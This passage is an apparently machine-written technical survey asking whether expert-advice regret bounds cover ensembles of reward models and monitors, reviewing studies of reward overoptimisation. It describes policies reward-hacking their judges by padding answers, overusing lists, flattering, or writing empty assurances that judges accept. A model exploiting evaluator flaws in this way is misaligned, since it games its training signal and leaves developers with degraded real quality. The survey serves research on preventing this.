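# Do expert-advice regret guarantees hold for ensembles of reward models and monitors?

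## The expert-advice guarantee and its conditions

In prediction with expert advice, a problem in machine learning theory, a learner makes a long series of decisions. Before each decision it receives advice from the same group of experts, and afterwards it receives feedback on how wrong each expert was. It starts with no information about which experts are reliable. The field's central result is that a simple rule for adjusting the weight given to each expert does almost as well over many rounds as the best single expert, for any sequence of events.

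AI developers have a problem that looks similar. They train language models against automatic evaluators, all of which make mistakes, and they often pool several evaluators in the hope that the pool will err less than its members do. Whether the theorem covers these pools depends on its conditions and on how the model being trained changes its behaviour in response to the evaluators, a complication that doesn't arise in problems like weather forecasting.

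### Policies and their judges

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that produces a response to any prompt. Developers commonly train it using a second model, called a reward model. They fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it scores the preferred responses higher. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring ones slightly more likely.

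A monitor flags unwanted behaviour by reading either the text that the policy writes or the policy's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. Developers also ask general-purpose language models for grades, a practice that *JudgePanel* (2026) describes as widespread and prone to systematic biases. Here, "judge" means any of these evaluators, and "true quality" means what developers want them to measure.

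No judge measures true quality exactly, and training can turn a small error into a large one. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does little harm when it only ranks a handful of ordinary responses, but a policy trained against it for thousands of steps may learn to pad everything it writes. Overoptimisation occurs when training, or just selecting high-scoring responses, keeps raising the judges' score while true quality stalls or falls.

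The usual argument for combining judges is statistical. If four judges make uncorrelated errors of equal variance, the error in their average score has a quarter of that variance. But averaging does not remove errors the judges share, as when all of them overrate the same response.

Decent evidence supports pooling judges as a way of measuring. *AGORA* (2026), a method that weights language-model judges by their learned reliability, beat a plain average on two standard sets of human-rated texts (0.556 against 0.521 on SummEval, 0.705 against 0.672 on Topical-Chat). With a pool of five good judges, it also beat the best single judge. Different kinds of judge may also catch different things. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour and an agent that investigates all come before the human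 responders.

A pool of judges can be a worse source of reward than a single judge. In *EvoLM* (2026), policies trained with a pool of five small language models as judges scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on the combining rule, while a policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the judges use their scales differently, so averaging their scores scrambles the ranking of responses.

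Developers mostly set the weights in such pools once. The strongest fixed pool among the baselines in *JudgeMoE* (2026) gives less weight to judges whose errors on validation data are large or highly correlated with other judges' errors, and uses the same weights for every example. *JudgePanel* notes that training methods that mix several reward signals also tend to fix their weights. The expert-advice guarantee depends on the algorithm changing the weights after every round.

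### Exponential weights

The problem goes back to work by David Blackwell, James Hannan and others in the 1950s, and took its present form, with experts, around 1990. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, analysed the worst case for yes-or-no predictions, assuming nothing about how the sequence arises. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the approach to any bounded loss with an algorithm they called Hedge, also known as exponential weights. They illustrated it with a gambler who divides his stake on each horse race among his friends according to how well they have been doing.

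There are N experts and T rounds. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every expert gives its advice.
2. The learner divides its trust among them, with a share pᵢ(t) for expert i in round t. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
3. The environment reveals the outcome. This fixes a loss ℓᵢ(t), between 0 and 1, for every expert.
4. The learner suffers the average of the experts' losses, weighted by its shares: a(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(t).

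Write Lᵢ(t) for the sum of expert i's losses up to and including round t. The exponential-weights rule makes each share proportional to the exponential of the expert's past losses with a minus sign:

pᵢ(t) = exp(−η Lᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lⱼ(t−1))

The positive number η is the learning rate. Instead of recomputing the sums, the learner can multiply expert i's weight by exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)) after each round and then rescale all the weights. The multiplication leaves the weight unchanged if the expert had no loss and reduces it more for larger losses. No expert's weight reaches zero, so an expert that starts poorly can recover.

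The measure of success is external regret, the name that Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, use for the gap between a forecasting strategy and the best single action. Let A be the learner's total loss and B the total loss of whichever expert turns out to have the lowest. Regret is A − B. The theorem, in the sharp form that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give it, is that with η = √(8 ln N / T)

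A − B ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1.

### Why the bound holds

The proof follows one quantity, the total weight before rescaling:

W(t) = Σᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ(t))

At the start no expert has lost anything, so W(0) = N. The proof bounds W(T) from below and above. W(T) cannot be very small, because it includes the best expert's weight. It also shrinks whenever the learner loses, because the learner loses only when experts with a good deal of weight lose.

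The lower limit takes one line. All the terms in the sum are positive and the best expert contributes exp(−ηB), so W(T) is at least that, and

ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ −ηB − ln N

For the upper limit, look at a single round. The update multiplies each weight by exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)), which gives

W(t)/W(t−1) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t))

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, with the learner's shares as the probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits averages of this kind. If a random quantity X lies between 0 and 1, then for any number s the logarithm of the average of exp(sX) is at most s times the average of X, plus s²/8. Here s is −η, and the average of X is the learner's own loss a(t):

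ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η a(t) + η²/8

Adding up all T rounds makes the intermediate weights on the left cancel:

ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≤ −ηA + η²T/8

Now put the two limits together. Since −ηB − ln N can be no larger than −ηA + η²T/8, dividing by η and rearranging leaves

A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small learning rate η makes the term (ln N)/η large, because the learner shifts weight away from bad experts slowly, while a large η makes the term ηT/8 large, because single rounds change the weights too much. At η = √(8 ln N / T), both terms equal √(T ln N / 8), and their sum is the bound in the theorem.

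No step of the proof depends on where the losses come from. Hoeffding's lemma applies in each round to any losses between 0 and 1, so the regret bound holds even if an opponent sees the learner's current weights and picks the losses that are worst for the learner. Freund and Schapire explicitly allow the losses to depend on these weights. The theorem therefore looks attractive for judges, because a policy under training is roughly this kind of opponent, and its behaviour depends on how the judges have scored it so far.

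### Four experts and 10,000 rounds

With four experts, ln N is about 1.386. Over 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is √(8 × 1.386 / 10,000), or about 0.033. Regret is at most √(5,000 × 1.386), or about 83, which is an average of about 0.008 per round on a scale where a completely wrong expert loses 1.

At this learning rate, an expert that is as wrong as possible in one round keeps about 97% of its weight before rescaling. An expert whose total loss is 100 units higher than another's has a twenty-eighth of the other's weight. Suppose one expert loses 0.10 in every round and the other three lose 0.15. The best expert starts with a quarter of the weight and has 64% after 1,000 rounds and 90% after 2,000. The learner's total regret is about 42, half of the theorem's bound. That half is the (ln N)/η term, the regret from finding out which expert is best. The other half covers less well-behaved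 sequences of losses.

Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round falls: over 40,000 rounds the bound is 167 in total and 0.004 per round. The number of experts matters even less. Eight experts instead of four raise the bound to 102, and 400 raise it to 173. (Extra experts are only worth having if one of them might turn out to be better than those already in the pool, and near-copies seldom are.)

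Setting the learning rate in this example requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, the learner can lower the rate each round. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that a rate of √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps regret below √(T ln N) no matter when the game stops. In this example, that bound is about 118.

In general, no algorithm can guarantee a regret much lower than 83. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that for large N and T there are losses on which no learner can improve on √((T/2) ln N) by more than a vanishing fraction. A better bound requires some extra fact about the problem. Freund and Schapire, for instance, prove a bound of √(2B ln N) + ln N when the learner knows beforehand that some expert will lose at most B in total. If B is 100 over the 10,000 rounds, the bound falls from 83 to 18.

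### From experts to judges

The translation is straightforward on paper:

| Expert advice | Judges |
|---|---|
| Expert | A single judge |
| Advice | The judge's score or verdict on a response |
| Learner | The rule that forms the aggregate, the single score or verdict from all the judges |
| Outcome | The true quality of the response |
| Loss | The judge's error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Environment | The prompts, together with the policy that answers them |

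The theorem bounds the weighted average of the judges' losses, but a developer usually wants to average the judges' scores and use the result as a reward. The loss that matters is then the error of the averaged score, which the theorem does not directly bound.

If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Squared error is convex. Suppose the true quality of a response is 0.6, and two equally weighted judges give it 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, while the averaged score of 0.7 has a squared error of only 0.01. With a convex loss, the aggregate therefore loses at most a(t) in every round, so its regret is at most the regret in the theorem.

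The guarantee is much stronger for squared error. On a bounded scale, squared error curves enough that the bound doesn't need the ηT/8 term. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) gives the bound as (ln N)/η, where the learning rate η can be as high as 1/2 for scores between 0 and 1. With four judges, total regret would then be at most 2 ln 4, about 2.8, however long training lasts.

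Monitors often give yes-or-no verdicts, which are harder to handle. A verdict is either right or wrong, so there is no intermediate value to average and Jensen's inequality doesn't help. Suppose one monitor always flags and another never does. If the learner combines them by any fixed rule that an opponent can predict, the opponent can make all the learner's verdicts wrong. One of the two monitors is still right at least half the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore makes 10,000 mistakes and the better monitor makes at most 5,000, so regret is at least 5,000.

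Randomizing solves this problem. Instead of averaging, the learner draws one expert at random according to the weights and follows it. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (Cohen and Mannor, 2017) presents the algorithm in this form. The learner's expected loss is then exactly a(t), and the bound of 83 applies to the expectation. By a result in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, the learner's actual loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 83 + 152 = 235 with 99% probability, where the 152 allows for unlucky draws. The opponent may know the weights and all earlier draws, but it must not know the current draw before it acts.

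The guarantee is weaker if the developer needs a deterministic vote, because the bound is then a multiple of the best monitor's errors rather than those errors plus a small term. If the developer halves a monitor's weight each time it errs and follows the weighted majority, the number of wrong verdicts is at most about 2.4 times the sum of the best monitor's errors and log₂ N.

### What the theorem requires

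The most demanding condition is feedback. After each round the learner has to find out the loss of every judge, including those it barely trusts, and this requires knowing the true quality of the response. Zhao, Hoi and Zhuang (2013), in *Active Learning with Expert Advice*, point out that the standard theory assumes this feedback is available, although true outcomes are often slow or expensive to get. They let the learner skip asking for the true outcome whenever all the judges' predictions are within a small δ of one another. The learner's averaged prediction is then within δ of every judge's, so under absolute error it can lose at most δ more than any of them. If the learner asks about 2,000 of 10,000 rounds and δ is 0.01, the skipped rounds add at most 80 to the regret. With four judges that roughly doubles the regret, but the learner needs 80% fewer labels. The algorithm LASeR faces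 a harsher restriction, in which the learner finds out the loss of only one judge per round, making this a bandit problem.

The learner must also use the feedback. If one of four judges is always exactly right and the other three are always as wrong as possible, equal weights that never change give an absolute error of 0.75 per round, or a regret of 7,500 over 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights keep the regret under 83. Adjusting the weights without knowing the true outcomes is not enough. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which applies expert-advice regret to people who label preferences for fine-tuning, examines expectation-maximisation, a common statistical method that estimates each labeller's reliability and the right answers together. The paper constructs a case in which one labeller is right in every round but the method's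 pooled estimate is as wrong as possible in every round, so its regret over T rounds is T, the maximum possible.

Losses have to be bounded, and the total harm has to be their sum. The range from 0 to 1 is only a convention. If a single error can cause a loss of up to M, the developer divides all losses by M, runs the algorithm, and gets a bound M times as large. This is harmless when M is 5. But if one undetected failure could be as harmful as 1,000 maximal ordinary errors, the bound for four judges over 10,000 rounds is about 83,000, which is more than the total loss from a maximal ordinary error in every round. Summing also assumes that the later rounds still happen after a loss in round 50, so that the learner can use what it has learned.

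The guarantee still holds if a judge is a black box or its developers retrain it halfway through, because the proof uses only the judge's losses. New judges can also join, although the basic setting has a fixed pool. For squared error, an algorithm by Mourtada and Maillard keeps regret low against each new judge from the round in which it joins. By their bound, if a judge joins alone in round 5,000 of 10,000, the learner's total loss from that round to the end exceeds the judge's by at most about 22.

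### What the guarantee compares

The theorem measures regret against the single judge that does best over the whole run, not against the best combination of judges or the best judge for each stretch of training. A combination can be much better than any of its members when their errors cancel. If one judge is reliable early on and another only later, after the policy has changed, the best single judge may be mediocre. The theory can handle such changes, but with a looser bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat every schedule of switches between experts as an expert itself. For four judges, 10,000 rounds and up to four switches, there are about 10¹⁷ schedules. Only the logarithm of that number enters the bound, so the allowed regret rises from 83 to about 444, or 0.044 per round, which might still be acceptable.

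The comparison also takes the rounds as they occurred. Freund and Schapire describe the benchmark in a repeated game as the best expert "for the particular sequence of moves that were actually played by the adversary". This is the only sensible benchmark for weather forecasting, since forecasts don't affect the weather. But a policy responds to the judge it is trained against. If the developer had relied on judge 3 alone from the beginning, the policy would have written other responses, and judge 3 might have done far worse or better on them than its record suggests. External regret leaves this out. Policy regret includes it by comparing against the loss each fixed choice would have incurred if the opponent had reacted to it, so it suits cases like spammers who adapt to a filter.

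A similar problem can arise when the experts have a stake in their weights. The crowdsourcing paper proves that Hedge can reward a worker for misreporting in an early round, because the lie may bring the worker more weight later. The regret bound still holds, since it applies to any reports. But the reports may be worse than honest ones, which would also make the best worker's record worse, and the bound compares the learner only with that record.

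The guarantee limits how far the learner's loss can exceed the best judge's, but it doesn't limit how large both losses can be. Suppose all four judges overrate flattering answers by 0.4, and the policy has learned to flatter in every response. Over 10,000 rounds, the best judge accumulates an absolute error of 4,000. Any weighted average of the four accumulates the same error, so its regret is zero.

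## Fixed combinations of reward models

Two papers from late 2023 shaped how researchers combine reward models. In both, the policy trained against an ensemble whose combining rule stayed fixed throughout training. The earlier paper's conclusions about how far such an ensemble prevents overoptimisation were optimistic, and the later paper's were much less so.

### Five small reward models and a gold model

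An experimenter has to know the true quality of many responses to detect overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than people could rate. They followed a method of Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. The gold model labels the training data for much smaller reward models, the policy trains against the small models, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses.

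The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the small ones had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so the experimenters also made a version of the data with a quarter of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

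Write Rᵢ(a) for the score that reward model i gives to response a, and k for the number of models. The experiment compared three rules:

- Mean: R̄(a) = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(a)
- Minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ(a)
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: R̄(a) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(a) − R̄(a))²

The number λ sets how heavily the variance rule penalizes disagreement. Suppose four models score a response 0.5, and the fifth, which has a flaw that the policy exploits, scores it 3.0. The mean is 1.0, the minimum is 0.5, and the variance is 1.0, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 also gives 0.5. If the policy exploits the flaw further and raises the fifth score to 5.5, the mean rises to 1.5 and the minimum stays at 0.5. The variance rule now gives −0.5, so under that rule, exploiting the flaw further lowers the policy's reward.

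Coste and colleagues tested the rules with two optimisation methods. In one, best-of-K selection, the policy writes K responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest aggregate score. All three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With the noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation at large K, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

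Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced it unless the experimenters added a KL penalty. This is a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting model. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough for both rules and barely lowered their gold scores. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its gold score noticeably.

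The spread of the five scores during training supports the explanation that a policy trained on the mean exploits the errors of individual models. With noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Ensembles of four models did better than ensembles of three, but five models did barely better than four.

The gold model is itself a reward model, which is a weakness of the design. If it overrates padded answers, the experiment counts padding as true quality and cannot detect any error that the small models learn from the gold model's labels.

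### Why no regret bound applies

None of these rules comes with a regret bound. The mean rule gives each of the k models weight 1/k at every step, however badly that model has performed. The minimum rule gives all the weight to whichever model scores the current response lowest, and the variance penalty also changes with each response. But both depend only on the models' scores, whereas exponential weights uses losses, which require knowing the true quality of each response.

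In this experiment, the gold model provided a measure of true quality. With all scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exponential weights updated using the gold model's scores could have kept the total squared error within 2 ln 5, about 3.2, of that of the best of the five models. Coste and colleagues used the gold model to label the preference data, choose the KL penalty and measure the results, but not to adjust the weights during training. This was realistic, because in practice people would have to supply that feedback for every response.

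### What the minimum rule guarantees

The minimum rule has a guarantee that needs no feedback. Let q(a) be the true quality of response a. If at least one judge does not overrate a, that judge's score is at most q(a), so the minimum is too. If this holds for every response, a policy with an average aggregate score of 0.7 has an average true quality of at least 0.7. A different judge can meet the condition for each response, so the guarantee can hold even if every judge overrates some responses and none is good overall.

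Coste and colleagues state the guarantee a little more strongly, as the absence of overoptimisation. Strictly, it is only a floor on true quality. The minimum score could rise from 0.3 to 0.5 while true quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the condition would still hold.

How much quality can the rule cost? Suppose training finds the response â with the highest minimum score, and let a* be some better response. Under the same condition,

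q(â) ≥ minᵢ Rᵢ(â) ≥ minᵢ Rᵢ(a*)

and therefore

q(a*) − q(â) ≤ q(a*) − minᵢ Rᵢ(a*)

The loss is at most the amount by which the harshest judge underrates the better response. If a* has a true quality of 0.9 and one judge gives it 0.4, the policy may choose a response worth only 0.4. Researchers call this general approach pessimism. It lowers the reward where the judges might be wrong, which means the policy will miss some good responses. Adding judges makes it more likely that at least one avoids overrating a bad response, but also that at least one underrates a good one.

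Reward models also have no natural zero, which is a practical problem when combining them. Standard training fits only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't affect the fit. Model A might score two responses 5 and 4 while model B scores them 0 and 2. The minimum then equals B's score for both responses, so A has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

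### Pretraining seeds and shared flaws

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google were mainly interested in where the errors of reward models come from. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text that each copy read. They then fine-tuned every copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

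This allowed them to compare pretraining ensembles with fine-tuning ensembles. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models, each built on a different pretrained copy. The five in a fine-tuning ensemble are all built on the same copy, much like those in the pools of Coste and colleagues. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that are faithful to the article (XSum/NLI). The preference data for the first two came from people, and a larger T5 reward model evaluated the results.

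The 25 models were about equally accurate on fresh pairs of ordinary responses. On TL;DR, average accuracy at the largest size was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. In best-of-64, a reward model gave the summary it scored highest an average of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models built on the same pretrained copy gave the selected summary 2.63, and models built on other copies gave it 2.35. Part of the apparent gain was therefore an error specific to the selecting model, and scores from models with the same pretraining revealed only about half as much of it as scores from the others.

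The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the original model, using the largest reward models. K was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Rule | TL;DR, pretraining ensemble | TL;DR, fine-tuning ensemble | Helpfulness, pretraining ensemble | Helpfulness, fine-tuning ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
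| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |

A single reward model scored 85.3 on TL;DR and 77.9 on Helpfulness. Every ensemble scored higher, and on TL;DR, varying the pretraining helped more than the choice of combination rule. The mean scored highest in all four columns, whereas Coste and colleagues had found it the least safe. The cautious rules scored slightly higher only with smaller reward models on TL;DR, where the errors of individual models are probably larger. A pretraining ensemble takes a lot of compute because the language model must be pretrained five times.

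Ensembles reduced overoptimisation under reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score by 1.39 for a single reward model, by 0.92 for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and by 0.45 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models, the score kept rising over the same range. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a different language model, PaLM 2, to compare responses, they saw more overoptimisation.

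They also found that the policies learned habits that every reward model in the ensemble favored. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the Helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against a pretraining ensemble. TL;DR summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Training for faithfulness produced very short news summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

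The minimum rule cannot help when every judge overrates the same response, because its condition then fails. The variance penalty cannot help either, because there is little variance to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a decent guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. They also suggest that training can push the policy far outside that data, to places where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

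Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, under assumptions they call mild, that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. Going from five models to twenty would then halve the bound on the remaining gap. But shared errors do not average out, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) also show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, so if all the models score lists too highly, averaging twenty of them reduces that error no more than averaging five.

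### Judges from different model families

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds may be too similar. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a more varied pool on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. They asked language models whether a solution was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assurances, for instance that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

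They then added three judges from other families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) and averaged the four logarithms. This rule is already fairly cautious. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Training became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found styles of argument that most of the judges accepted.

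Rentschler and Roberts got better results when they returned to using the policy as its own judge and included the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small fraction of problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly at 1%. The combining rule did not contribute to this improvement. For policies whose responses are harder to check, providing true answers for even 1% of problems may take a lot of work.

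### A single formula for pessimism

The rules of Coste and colleagues were heuristics, and λ was a number to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. They treat the reward r for a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. In a pool, p can simply give each judge's score the probability 1/k. An imaginary adversary replaces p by another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p, a measure of how different the two distributions are. The pessimistic reward is

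r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

The adversary's best choice is Q(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. With this Q, the cost β KL(Q‖p) equals −E_Q[r] − β ln Z. The two expected rewards cancel, which leaves

r̃ = −β ln( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/β) )

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution much, so r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the judge with the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

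Scores from a real pool of judges need not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten judges give a response 0.9 and the other two, which detected a problem, give it 0.1. The mean is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.1.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.28 |

At β = 0.05, the variance rule gives a lower score than any judge did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the judges' scores could justify this.

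The adversary's weights have the same exponential form as Hedge's, but the exponent uses each judge's score for the current response instead of its accumulated past loss. A judge gains weight by scoring the current response low, whether or not it has been accurate, so the shared form does not restore the regret bound.

The paper mostly improves the choice of rule. A developer who already runs a pool can compute r̃ from the existing scores, and for a normal distribution the paper offers a default λ by setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty. This default can penalize variance severely. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, whereas they used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning experiments. Hahami and colleagues allow β to differ from the KL coefficient, and they suspect that tuning λ has been compensating for badly calibrated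 judges. With only five judges, the typical relative error in the estimated variance is √(2/4), or about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is still unknown whether the exact formula trains better policies than the older rules. If all judges give the same score, r̃ equals that score whatever β is.

### Cheaper ways to be cautious

Every reward model in an ensemble has to score every response. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that, for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long per batch as a single reward model, and about four hours to train instead of one.

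In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory and training time an ensemble needs by putting three scoring layers on one network and taking the lowest score. The gold score was similar to that of three separate reward models. However, the three layers have even more in common than the members of a fine-tuning ensemble, so the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they would also share more errors.

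Fu and Xue went further and merged the pool into one model. They started with a mixture-of-experts network, where "experts" are parallel blocks inside a single model rather than separate advisers. One block is always active, and a router picks two, four or six of seven others for each piece of text. After training this network on preference data, they averaged the blocks' parameters, with a fixed weight of 0.75 for the always-active block and learned weights for the others. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

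The merged model was roughly as good as a mean ensemble. The policy trained with the six-block version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble's policy and lost 17.6%, with ties in the rest. The four-block version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Both versions beat the minimum rule more clearly. The merged model still allowed some overoptimisation, as the gold score fell after its peak.

A fairer test of pooling might hold the total size of the judges constant. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared one reward model with three smaller ones under the variance penalty. The pool did worse in all four TL;DR settings. In the worst of these, its policy beat a human-written summary only 6.1% of the time, against 21.0% with the single model, and using larger reward models did not fix the problem. On AlpacaFarm,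 a set of general instructions, the pool did better in both settings (38.3% against 26.9%, and 46.9% against 42.3%). Most of the pool's figures come from one training run each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but pooling weak judges clearly does not always help.

Ono and colleagues' own method is pessimistic but uses only one reward model. In their training algorithm, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The method calculates how small a change to the reward model's last layer would move a response to the other side of the average. If a small change is enough, the response counts for less, or even counts in the opposite direction. The method added almost no time and had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In one of those five, it reached 60.0%, compared with 6.1%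 for the pool. With a very weak KL penalty, however, quality still collapsed.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies single-judge pessimism to best-of-K. A second network learns to predict features computed inside the reward model. The method uses this network's prediction error on a new response as a measure of how unfamiliar the response is, and subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. This targets the case Eisenstein and colleagues worried about, where judges agree because none of them was trained on anything similar. It can also penalise good responses that are unfamiliar.

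Some training methods have no separate reward models to combine. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the reward is implicit in how much more likely the policy makes a response than the original model did. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies and takes the lowest of their implicit rewards, so it needs extra policies instead of extra reward models.

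Developers can also keep retraining the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a gold model labelled the current policy's responses, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained again. They tried combining old and new reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. They also tried training one new model on the preference data from all rounds, which helped most. This method requires new labels in every round, and training the reward model takes more compute as the number of rounds grows. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

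## Picking the best-scored of many responses with a panel of judges

In best-of-K selection, the developer picks the response with the highest average score from the judges out of K candidates. Afrin and Shihab worked out how much harm the errors that remain after averaging can do. Best-of-K is simple enough to analyse exactly because it involves no training, but it still favours responses that the judges overrate.

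### Quality, offset and error

For a given prompt, the analysis splits judge i's score for response a into three parts:

Rᵢ(a) = q(a) + bᵢ + eᵢ(a)

q(a) is the true quality of response a. The offset bᵢ is judge i's average error over all the responses the policy might write to this prompt, and eᵢ(a) is the judge's remaining error on response a. Suppose a judge overrates the policy's answers to a medical question by 0.2 on average, but overrates one that cites a study by 0.5. Then bᵢ is 0.2, and eᵢ(a) for that answer is 0.3.

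The offset raises the scores of all K responses equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Only the differences between responses to the same prompt matter, and a judge can be much worse at these than its overall record suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scored response achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of pairs, asking the judge to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

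### The effective number of judges

Averaging the scores of J judges gives

R̄(a) = q(a) + b̄ + ē(a)

where b̄ is the average offset and ē(a) the average error. Suppose that each judge's error has variance s² and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of ē is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to s², and J(J−1) covariances, each equal to rs², so

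Var(ē) = (1/J²)(Js² + J(J−1)rs²) = s²(1/J + (J−1)r/J)

The variance is s²/J if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, which is the usual benefit of averaging, and s² if they are perfectly correlated, in which case extra judges don't help. For correlations in between, the variance falls towards rs², but never below it, as the panel grows.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

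J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)r)

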